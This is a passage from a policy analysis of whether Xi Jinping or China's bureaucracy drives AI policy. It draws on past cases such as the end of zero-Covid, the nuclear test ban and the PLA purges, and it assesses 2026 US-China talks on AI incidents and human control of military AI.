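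Some local governments were ahead of both. In 2020 the city of Beijing backed a research institute for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human abilities, and in 2023 it published measures to promote the field. Shanghai announced its own AGI programme four days before the Politburo met. Johnson treats the provinces as testing grounds for goals the centre had already set, but the dates are also consistent with the centre adopting ideas from local governments.

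Singer expected the plan to fall short because it relied on private investors and indebted local governments. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups had dropped by nearly half in early 2025. The state has since found other money. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the analyst Paul Triolo reports that some large banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%, and that several AI and chip firms had gone public. Singer's argument in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that rapid adoption will expose competing priorities within the bureaucracy is harder to dismiss. The NDRC has to spread AI through the economy, but it is also rumoured to be commissioning a large study of how AI will affect jobs.

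### From a slogan to the October guidelines

Xi introduced the phrase "new productive forces" on visits to the provinces in 2023 to mean growth that comes from advanced technology rather than from more labour and investment. He has returned to it at every annual session of the legislature since. According to the state news site Huanqiu, he told provinces in 2024 to adapt it to local conditions, and in 2025 he called scientific and industrial innovation its basic path. Other leaders then added their own interpretations. He Lifeng, for example, argued in People's Daily in November 2025 that competition between great powers is essentially competition in productive forces (translation in Bishop 2025, *He Lifeng on New Quality Productive Forces*).

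The joint Party and cabinet guidelines followed on 9 October 2026. National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) reports that, according to an NDRC official, the guidelines turn Xi's statements since July 2023 into 19 tasks. The state's own account therefore fits the leader model. But the process took more than three years, and the tasks cover details that Xi is unlikely to have settled in his speeches, such as punitive damages for patent infringement and how universities license research to small firms.

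On 21 October the general offices of the Party and the cabinet issued a second document, on integrating technological and industrial innovation, the path Xi had named in March 2025. Both documents are "Opinions", which give direction but do not bind like a law, as National Law Review's *China Issues "Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation* (2026) explains.

Xi warned against blind investment before the October guidelines were issued. In March 2024 he told officials not to rush headlong into projects and create bubbles, but many did so anyway. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments raced to build datacentres to meet official targets, often without considering demand or whether the grid could supply enough power. In July 2025 Xi asked a Party conference whether every province really needed to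 develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

These officials were probably not defying him. A provincial secretary who heard Xi praise high technology every year could reasonably conclude that building a datacentre was safer for his career than building none. Much of the waste Xi complained about came from officials responding to his own slogan. The threat of punishment in the October guidelines gave them a reason to consider the losses too.

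Xi's words on AI risk appear almost unchanged in the guidelines. The drafters called for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, as Xi had at the study session nearly eighteen months earlier. He had repeated the formula in July 2026 and added that AI must always remain under human control, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : la Chine adopte de nouvelles orientations*. The leaders were still asking for these systems in October, so officials had presumably not finished building them. An emergency system needs an agency to run it and someone with the power to shut a model down, and Xi named neither in his published remarks.

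### How suddenly can he change course?

For almost three years China tried to stop every outbreak of Covid-19 with lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine. State media credited Xi with commanding the effort personally, and he defended it at the Party congress in October 2022. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the policy. People with mild infections could stay at home, and most public places stopped asking for a test result. Quarantine for travellers from abroad ended on 8 January 2023.

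The end of zero-Covid in December 2022 is the best recent evidence for the leader model. No ministry could have ended a policy so closely tied to Xi, and the whole country changed course within weeks. But on 10 November the Standing Committee, with Xi in the chair, had already discussed twenty measures to loosen the controls. Local governments were running out of money for tests, and the Omicron variant was spreading faster than they could trace it. Protests broke out in several cities in late November after a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, where residents had lived under lockdown for months. Guangzhou lifted many of its restrictions a week before the national change. Xi may have chosen freely or accepted that the policy was already failing.

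The state prepared poorly for the end of its Covid testing regime. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster, and pharmacies ran out of fever medicine. The government reported nearly 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, and most outside estimates of the total were far higher. Xi could end the testing regime with one decision, but vaccinating the elderly would have taken months of work by local officials.

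The campaign against technology companies began just as abruptly. On 3 November 2020 the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised China's financial regulators ten days earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported that month, citing Chinese officials, that Xi had made the decision himself, though no official account confirms this.

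Over the next year the campaign spread well beyond Ant. The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, the CAC moved against DiDi, and the press regulator limited children to three hours of online games a week. The Party and the State Council banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects. Permission probably came from the top, since regulators would hardly have acted against so many national champions without it. But the agencies seem to have chosen the targets and methods themselves, using that permission to act on old complaints.

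The campaign took much longer to end. On 16 March 2022, after a crash in Chinese technology shares, Liu He promised to finish it soon, and the Politburo said much the same in April. But in July the CAC fined DiDi about 8 billion yuan, and the company could not register new users again until January 2023. Regulators closed their case against Ant with a fine in July 2023, sixteen months after Liu's promise. Sheehan links the leadership's rethinking of control and development to the shock of ChatGPT, but ChatGPT came out eight months after Liu spoke, so the economy was probably the earlier reason.

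According to the Wall Street Journal, Xi could stop a share offering in a day. But to restore confidence, several agencies had to close their cases, and companies had to believe that the agencies would not open new ones.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Outside analysts rely heavily on Xi's speeches, which are a biased sample. The Diplomat criticises two well-known books on Chinese foreign policy, by Rush Doshi and Elizabeth Economy, for treating central documents and Xi's speeches as a guide to what the state does. Almost any government would look like one person's work if historians read only the leader's speeches. Staff usually draft the speeches, and Xinhua cuts a whole afternoon's discussion to a page or two.

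Rankings and media coverage are also hard to interpret. In 2025 Xi appeared less often in People's Daily and skipped a summit of the BRICS group of large emerging economies, which led to talk of his decline. China Media Project (2026) judged at the time that observers were overstating the change. Lingua Sinica (2026) offers a simpler explanation. Li Qiang went to some summits in Xi's place, and Chinese media did not repeat the news of Li's trips as they would have for Xi, so mentions of Li did not rise.

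The signatures on a rule show which agencies agreed to it, but they reveal little about Xi, who does not sign rules of this kind whether or not he cares about them.

Outsiders do not see Xi's briefings. Cai Qi runs the Party's General Office, which manages Xi's paperwork and schedule, and in June 2026 he also became head of the Party's training school for senior officials. Reuters' *China's Cai Qi cements spot as Xi confidant* calls his combination of posts a "rare concentration of power". Cai also chairs the commission above the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), so a CAC report on AI risk could reach Xi through him.

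Xi's private view of that risk is unknown. At the study session he said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", but he could have meant losing control of AI within three years, or mainly chatbots that criticise the Party. Analysts also disagree about his hopes for AI. Johnson reads the April session as a tacit endorsement of AGI, while the writer Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina collection, finds official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse".

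Some future events would give clearer evidence for one model or the other. The leader model would gain support if Xi imposed an AI policy that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had all resisted and they complied within weeks, or if a clause that first appeared in his own remarks survived every draft. The bureaucratic model would gain support if AI policy changed direction while Xi was silent, if two agencies applied one of his instructions in incompatible ways, or if the call for risk-warning systems was repeated again without an agency to run them. A cap on the computing power used to train models, which Xi has not publicly ordered, would be the hardest test because nearly every agency would lose something.

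### The middle position

AI Plus fits well with the middle position, in which Xi sets the direction and agencies choose the content until he intervenes. He made the subject a priority, and officials chose the sectors, targets and dates.

The middle position, that others decide policy until Xi intervenes, can explain any outcome after the fact. To be useful, it has to predict when he will intervene. In the two cases where he did so suddenly, the issue had come to threaten public order or challenge the state's authority. AI has not yet done either, which may be why he has mostly left it to others.

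The Nvidia dispute shows how hard it is to know when Xi has intervened. When President Trump allowed the H200 sales, he said Xi had "responded positively", but Chinese agencies then held up most purchases. American officials had no way of knowing whether Xi had been polite to Trump and told the agencies something else, or had left the matter to them.

The datacentre boom casts doubt on another assumption of the middle position, that agencies change course once Xi has spoken. He warned against a rush in 2024, questioned it in 2025 and still needed a threat of punishment in October 2026. His interventions worked fastest when they stopped something a few officials controlled, such as a share offering, and were weakest when thousands of local officials had to judge how much investment was too much. If that threat works better than the earlier warnings, provinces should approve fewer new datacentres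 in 2027.

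## What part does the military play?

Xi Jinping's formal power is greatest over the armed forces. The constitution makes him, as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), personally responsible for its decisions. The view that one leader decides policy should therefore fit the People's Liberation Army (PLA) better than it fits any ministry. But on three occasions between 2007 and 2023, foreign officials doubted that China's diplomats, or even its leader, knew what the PLA was doing.

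### A separate chain of command

The Central Military Commission (CMC) is formally two bodies, one of the Party and one of the state, with the same members. The state CMC and the State Council both answer to the legislature and are formally equal, so neither Premier Li Qiang nor any minister can give the PLA orders. In practice, the PLA answers to the Party, through Xi.

Chinese law also leaves the military to regulate itself. The Legislation Law lets the CMC write regulations for the armed forces, and the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law let it set the rules for military networks and data. The 2023 generative AI measures would not cover most military systems anyway, because they apply only to services for the public. This is not unusual, since the European Union's AI Act also exempts purely military systems. But it means that a PLA laboratory can train a model without filing it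 with the CAC, and that a limit negotiated by civilian agencies would apply to the PLA's datacentres only if the CMC issued a matching order.

Several military bodies handle AI. Asia Society counts the Equipment Development Department and the Science and Technology Committee of the Central Military Commission (CMC) among the main institutions that bring civilian technology into the forces. The department runs weapons development, and the committee advises on longer-term research. The Academy of Military Sciences and the National University of Defense Technology do their own research. Since April 2024, separate forces for space, cyberspace and information networks have reported directly to the CMC.

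According to Asia Society, the executive vice premier heads the office of Xi's commission on military-civil fusion. Ding Xuexiang is now executive vice premier and also chairs the science commission. Below Xi, he is probably the official best placed to see what the military and civilian sides are both doing with AI.

Civilian organisations do much of the military's AI work. In a 2025 CSET report, Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined more than 2,800 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found many civilian companies and universities among the winners. A company could therefore follow the CAC's rules for its public chatbot and supply the PLA with a version that those rules do not cover.

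The PLA has a clear reason to resist limits on military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an adversary does. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make.

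### How China came to sign the test ban

The best-documented case of a weapons limit passing through this system is the treaty to ban all nuclear test explosions, which the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva began negotiating in January 1994. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had paused their testing, but China had not. It had carried out 39 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States.

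China's weapons scientists, and the officers who oversaw them, strongly objected to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). They wanted smaller and lighter warheads for a new generation of mobile and submarine-launched missiles, and they needed tests to be sure of the designs. American laboratories could check their warheads with computer simulations and decades of test data. Chinese laboratories had much less of both, so a ban would preserve China's disadvantage. China also wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998), by Zou Yunhua, a PLA officer who worked on the negotiations, presents signing as a real sacrifice.

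The diplomats' case for a nuclear test ban rested on China's reputation. China had called for the abolition of nuclear weapons since its first test in 1964, and most of the developing countries it claimed to speak for wanted the test ban. In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made the treaty permanent, partly in return for a promise to finish a test ban by 1996. China tested a weapon four days later and another in August, and Japan froze most of its grant aid in protest.

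Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who interviewed Chinese arms control specialists for *Social States* (2008), thinks such disapproval was the main reason China signed the treaty. The treaty limited China's military capability and brought few material rewards, so he argues that the leaders signed because they wanted good standing and feared isolation.

In a 2000 article on China's arms control policy, Evan Medeiros, later President Obama's chief adviser on Asia, and Bates Gill described a conflict between China's diplomats and its military. Only the top leadership could settle it, because the Foreign Ministry and the weapons establishment had no shared superior below that level. The leadership, under Jiang Zemin, who was both General Secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, sided with the diplomats. No minutes of the meeting where this was decided are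 public.

China's nuclear weapons establishment got some benefits from the negotiations over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China tested six times during the talks. In June 1996 it dropped its demand that the treaty allow civil nuclear explosions, in return for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider them. It also won a late change that made on-site inspections harder to approve, by requiring 30 votes in the treaty's 51-member council. China carried out its 45th test on 29 July 1996 and announced that it would stop testing. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen signed the treaty on 24 September.

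By July the laboratories may have had most of the data they wanted, so it is hard to tell whether Jiang overruled the military or waited until it had less reason to object. A bureaucratic account explains the timing and the concessions, but the weapons establishment is unlikely to have chosen a permanent ban.

The negotiations also strengthened the diplomats at home. In 1997 the Foreign Ministry created an arms control department under Sha Zukang, who had led the delegation in Geneva. That department now also handles AI. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Medeiros credits a growing community of arms control specialists, and American pressure, for much of China's wider acceptance of non-proliferation rules.

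China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but still has not ratified it. The government sent it to the legislature, which has never voted on it. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, including China and the United States, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. China may be waiting for the United States to ratify first, or the PLA may want to keep the option of testing. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it, and the head of the treaty's monitoring organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a test.

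China's leaders would find it harder to limit military AI than nuclear weapons. China had one nuclear test site and a small community of weapons scientists, whereas AI work is spread across the services, the arms makers and hundreds of civilian suppliers.

### Who knew about the satellite, the fighter and the balloon?

Chinese diplomats and military officers argued over the same text in the test ban talks, but they seem to have communicated much less about the anti-satellite test of 11 January 2007. The PLA destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a missile that day, scattering more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. Foreign Ministry officials at first appeared to know nothing about the test, and the ministry took 12 days to confirm it. American officials wondered whether Hu Jintao, then China's leader, had known about it.

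Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2007 that the PLA had probably kept diplomats out of China's anti-satellite test that January. After speaking to people in China, Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis concluded in 2008 that the test was a planned step in a long programme, which the leadership had approved without expecting such a strong reaction. Both accounts could be right, since Hu Jintao could have approved the programme as chairman of the Central Military Commission without anyone asking the Foreign Ministry how other countries would respond.

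In January 2011, China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, made its maiden flight hours before Hu Jintao received the American defence secretary, Robert Gates. When Gates raised it, Hu and the civilians around him seemed surprised, and Hu assured Gates that the timing had nothing to do with his visit. Some observers thought generals who disliked better relations with Washington had meant the flight as an insult. However, plane-watchers had been posting photographs of the jet's runway trials for weeks. Hu may have known about the aircraft but not the date, or he may have pretended to be surprised. Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment reviewed incidents of this kind in 2012 and thought poor coordination was a more likely cause than defiance.

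The 2023 balloon is harder to explain as a scheduled test. It entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January and was above Montana, where the United States keeps nuclear missiles, days before Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due in Beijing. On 3 February China's Foreign Ministry expressed regret and called it a weather airship blown off course by wind. Blinken postponed his trip that day, and an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart.

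In June 2023, President Biden said that Xi had not known where the Chinese balloon was. Others argue that Xi must have known about the programme, since American officials said that PLA balloons had flown over more than 40 countries. A third view is that hardliners wanted to spoil Blinken's visit, but no one has produced evidence for this. The Pentagon later said that the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States, which makes an accident more plausible.

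None of these cases proves that the PLA disobeyed an order. The simplest explanation is that the leader approved programmes, officers chose dates and routes, and the Foreign Ministry found out late. Xi abolished the four general departments that had run the PLA on the CMC's behalf in order to tighten control, but the balloon flew seven years later. If a Chinese military AI system caused an incident abroad, Chinese diplomats might again know less about it than the foreign officials contacting them.

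### From Lima to Shenzhen

The two clearest promises on military AI come from meetings between presidents. At one of them, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their published summaries of the meeting. It covers the decision to launch but not software that detects an attack or recommends a response, which a commander short of time might trust too much.

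Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a broader understanding on American television. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Later in the interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

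Under Bessent's first version, a drone could not choose a single truck to hit without a person taking part. The second would allow that if a person had ordered the campaign. Neither version specifies whether "involved" means approving each strike or just switching the system on.

China's account is much less detailed. Xinhua's Chinese readout has one sentence on AI, after drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. Rediff (2026) translates it as a call to "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this call to Xi, does not present it as a joint agreement, and does not mention military decisions. Xi had used similar words at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's summary of those talks. A Chinese official who read only the November text would therefore have no reason to think that the two countries had agreed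 to anything new on weapons.

VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States did issue a joint text that day, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. In it they promise a dialogue on nuclear risks but do not mention AI.

Trump was vague too, announcing "joint guardrails" on AI without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on minimum safeguards but "did not get into definitions", according to HuffPost's Greek edition, citing Reuters. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported joint safeguards as something Trump had said, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). By late November neither government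 had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific agreement. Or Xi may have agreed aloud, and his staff may have left it out of the Chinese readout because publishing it would commit the PLA to a rule that nobody in the CMC had worked through. The readout lists Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming among those present, but no military officers. Xi commands the PLA, so he could make a promise without a general beside him, but he would need several generals to decide which weapons it covered.

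Chinese staff were willing to publish the nuclear line in 2024, so their silence in 2026 is unlikely to be habit. A Chinese statement that repeats or denies Bessent's wording could settle the question. A more practical step may come from September, when the two governments planned a channel for AI incidents and a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

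### A commission of two

The Central Military Commission, which would have to turn a promise into orders, had seven members in 2022. By November 2026 only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin were left. The table follows the chronology in The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

| Member in 2022 | Main role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In post |
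| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Investigation from January 2026, expulsion in September |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expulsion in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister in 2023 | Disappeared from view in August 2023, expulsion in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff | Investigation from January 2026, expulsion in September |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Expulsion in October 2025 |
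| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Vice-chairman since October 2025, Politburo member since October 2026 |

The leadership accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). Zhang had been a close ally of Xi. By February 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had counted more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022. The Party's October plenum confirmed 33 expulsions, including Zhang's and Liu's. Of those expelled, 16 were senior military officials, according to Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến chưa từng thấy* (2026), a Vietnamese report.

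The purge has also reached people who connect the PLA to civilian technology. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* lists Lei Fanpei, who ran the daily work of the military-civil fusion commission's office, among those expelled. It also lists Jin Zhuanglong, the former head of MIIT, and former heads of the state nuclear, shipbuilding and missile companies. The article relays reporting from the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Party.

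One reading is that Xi now controls the PLA more completely than ever, because he could remove his own senior general and nobody visibly stopped him. The PLA's newspaper takes a similar view, claiming that the expulsions ended a political danger (The New Indian Express, *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece*, 2026). Su Tzu-yun, a defence researcher in Taiwan cited by The Tribune, agrees that the vacancies may tighten Xi's hold, but thinks they make the commission less able to function.

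The purges can also be read as a sign that Xi lacks full control, since a leader who had it would not need to purge so many men he had promoted himself. Chen Pokong, a US-based commentator, told the Epoch Times that the empty seats reflect Xi's insecurity and unresolved struggles at the top. Better evidence comes from the PLA itself. In early December the CMC issued new promotion rules that stress loyalty, and RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política* quotes the army newspaper's admission that judging loyalty remains "difficult" because some officers hide their motives. Xi can dismiss any general, but the newspaper's account suggests he has trouble identifying which ones are disloyal.

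Both readings can be true, because the power to remove officers is different from the knowledge needed to run an army. The purge makes it easier for Xi to issue a sudden order on AI, but perhaps harder for the military to carry it out. Officers who fear investigation are unlikely to argue with a limit on military AI, or to report that their units are ignoring it. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found in August that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts. Such officers would have little authority over a programme that crosses several services. The PLA still operates, however. Soha cites a Taiwanese security official who said in November that dozens of Chinese warships had been holding unannounced exercises.

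The PLA has also lost its seat on the Politburo Standing Committee. General Liu Huaqing, who had spent part of his career in weapons research, held one during the test ban talks, but no officer has since he retired in 1997. By the autumn of 2026 the wider Politburo had no military member either, until the October plenum promoted Zhang Shengmin, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*. Zhang made his career as a political officer and anti-corruption investigator, and Soha, relaying the New York Times, notes that he has little experience of commanding operations. He is better placed to tell Xi which officers are corrupt than to explain how a limit on AI would weaken the PLA in a war. Su thinks the commission's empty seats may not be filled until the Party congress in the second half of 2027.

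## How quickly could China agree to AI limits and put them into effect?

Xi Jinping could order the PLA to accept a limit on AI in an afternoon, but his officers would need much longer to carry it out. Civilian policy has the same gap between a decision and its effects, so China can look very fast or very slow depending on whether one measures the time to decide or the time to implement.

The process has four stages, each worth timing separately. First, China's leaders have to treat a proposal as something they must decide. Second, the Chinese bodies concerned have to settle what to ask for and what to give up. Third, negotiators have to agree on a text with the other government. Finally, officials have to carry it out at home, through orders, licences, inspections and punishments that change what companies and soldiers do.

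| Stage | Leader model | Bureaucratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Slow until the General Secretary takes an interest, then immediate | Ministries may study the subject for years without the authority to decide |
| Position | Days or weeks, because one person chooses | Months, because each body can object or ask for changes |
| Text | Fast if the other government wants a deal | Slow, because negotiators keep referring changes home |
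| Carrying out | Fast and uniform | Slowest of all, and uneven between agencies, provinces and companies |

A slow start is consistent with either model, whether one leader or a bureaucracy decides Chinese AI policy, and how quickly the two governments agree on a text depends as much on Washington as on Beijing. The two models differ most on how China settles its own position and how it carries out an agreement. Outsiders seldom see Chinese agencies settle a position, so what happens after an agreement is better evidence of which model is right.

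The AI talks between the United States and China are the closest thing to a test of how quickly China could agree to limits, though not a demanding one. Their published agenda covers risks, testing methods and warnings, but no cap on AI development. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. China has therefore not had to respond to an American offer of mutual limits.

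### Six bodies in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The talks took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sheehan lists six Chinese bodies that took part, in the order China's readout named them: the MFA, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. As far as he knows, the Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

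Six months is a long time to arrange one meeting, but the delay does not show which government was slow. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans came to the meeting to discuss safety, but the Chinese side wanted an end to American export controls. He describes the Chinese participants as foreign policy experts, although four of the six Chinese bodies that took part regulate, fund or plan technology. Perhaps those four sent officials who handle foreign relations.

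China had evidently settled on a position by then, at least on chips. Six bodies could probably agree easily on a request for chips, because it required nothing of any of them. It would have been harder for them to agree on testing or limiting Chinese models.

No second round of talks followed before Biden left office in January 2025, and the two governments did not return to the subject for another sixteen months. The new American administration was at first hostile to AI regulation, so the Chinese bureaucracy was not the only cause of the delay.

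### Four months to a dialogue, five days to a channel

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks, and the two governments announced that they would start a new AI dialogue. Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, had reportedly discussed it with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, before the summit.

The first session took place four months later, on 20 September, during trade talks in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce calls it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, which was then in its eighth round.

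Bessent proposed a system at the New York talks for the US and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to set up the system.

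The fastest step in the record took five days. Chinese officials may have seen the idea earlier, but the summit gave them a deadline, and someone senior enough to approve it was already in the country. The leader model explains this speed well.

The two sides also saved time by leaving difficult questions out of the text for officials to work out later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

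### What was working by December 2026

| Date | Step | Who led for China | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Agreement to hold AI talks | Xi Jinping | One meeting, in Geneva |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks | MFA, with five other bodies | No second round |
| 14 May 2026 | Beijing summit, followed by the announcement of a new dialogue | Xi, after reported preparation by the finance ministry | First session in September |
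| 20 September 2026 | First AI dialogue inside the trade talks | He Lifeng | Next session planned for 27 November |
| 25 September 2026 | Agreement on an incident channel | Xi | Not yet working in mid-November |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen summit | Xi | A pledge of more cooperation on AI |

The incident channel was still not operational on 16 November, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Senior officials were contacting each other directly instead. Six days earlier, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command.

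In its readout of the Shenzhen summit, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent made his remarks about human control of military AI afterwards, on television.

Preparations for the next dialogue continued through the trade mechanism, and Taiwan's United Daily News reported that it would take place on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to actual limits. It is unclear from public reports whether the session took place as planned.

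The Cold War hotline is a rough comparison. American and Soviet negotiators signed the agreement for a direct link between Washington and Moscow on 20 June 1963, and the link opened ten weeks later, on 30 August. The AI channel had had the same amount of time by early December 2026. But the hotline was a simpler project, because its agreement already specified the circuits and equipment.

An AI channel also depends on steps taken inside China before anyone sends a warning. A company has to notice that a model has done something dangerous and tell a regulator. Chinese rules already require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but an AI incident may not look like a cyberattack. An official must then judge whether the event threatens the United States, and someone must have the authority to tell a foreign government about a Chinese failure. The Ministry of State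 Security would probably want a say, as would the PLA if the model had a military use. None of these bodies is part of He Lifeng's trade team.

American officials cause delays too. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) relays a report that disagreements within the American administration have slowed work on the military crisis memorandum, also planned in September. Two existing military working groups met in November, one in Washington and one in Shanghai. Both governments seem to find it easier to reconvene an old group than to start a new arrangement.

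### Why the trade channel took the lead

Organisational routine explains part of the change from Geneva. The trade mechanism already had delegations, staff and a calendar, so adding a session on AI required no new institution. The MFA had no comparable series of meetings on AI after 2024.

China should also be able to settle a position faster with He Lifeng in charge because of his rank. He Lifeng is a vice premier and Politburo member with strong ties to the NDRC. The MFA department that led in Geneva was one of several equals and could only ask the CAC or MIIT for a concession. A vice premier can push harder for one, although the CAC has its own patron in Cai Qi.

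The change is weaker evidence about Chinese politics than it first appears, because Trump had already given the subject to Bessent, whose counterpart was He Lifeng. Soon after the May summit, Sheehan had called He Lifeng the most logical choice, but also saw a strong possibility that the MFA's arms control department would lead. If Trump had chosen Rubio, China might well have sent its diplomats again.

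Putting AI inside the trade talks may also have made the incident channel easier to accept. In Geneva the Chinese delegation raised export controls in the AI meeting. In New York the two sides could argue about chips in the trade session, so the AI proposal could stay narrow.

A trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks. The Ministry of Commerce speaks for the AI dialogue, and the same ministry threatened countermeasures against new American technology restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI dialogue could stop too, at a time when mistrust would make warnings more valuable.

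He Lifeng's team also lacks the people who test AI models. Sheehan suggests that the CAC could lead a working group on testing within a larger delegation, which would bring its standards committee, TC260, into the talks. That would add expertise, but the delegation would also need another agency's consent.

The trade channel does not build new institutions quickly either. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, and the White House said in September that it had begun operating. But the board first met on 13 November, by video, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That was six months after the agreement, even though both leaders cared about trade and their officials knew the subject well.

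### The carbon pledge

Xi has once before committed China to a far-reaching limit and left the details for later. In a video address to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2020, he said that China would aim to peak its carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060. The pledge was unilateral, so he did not have to negotiate a text with other countries. Researchers at Tsinghua University, led by the veteran climate negotiator Xie Zhenhua, had been modelling long-term emissions paths since 2019, but the ministries had published no plan for reaching the new goal when he spoke.

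The plans came later. A leading group under Vice Premier Han Zheng first met in May 2021, and the NDRC handled the group's daily work. In October 2021, thirteen months after Xi's speech, the Party and the State Council published overall guidance, and the State Council then issued an action plan for the 2030 peak. MIIT and other ministries issued the plan for industry in August 2022, nearly two years after the speech. Provinces published their plans over roughly the same period and later.

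Local officials overreacted before they had detailed instructions. Some restricted energy-intensive factories so abruptly that in July 2021 the Politburo criticised "campaign-style" carbon reduction. Power shortages followed that autumn, and the leaders gave more weight to energy security. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor, two research groups, counted permits for 106 gigawatts of new coal power in 2022, about four times as much as the year before. This did not break the pledge, which allowed emissions to rise until the end of the decade.

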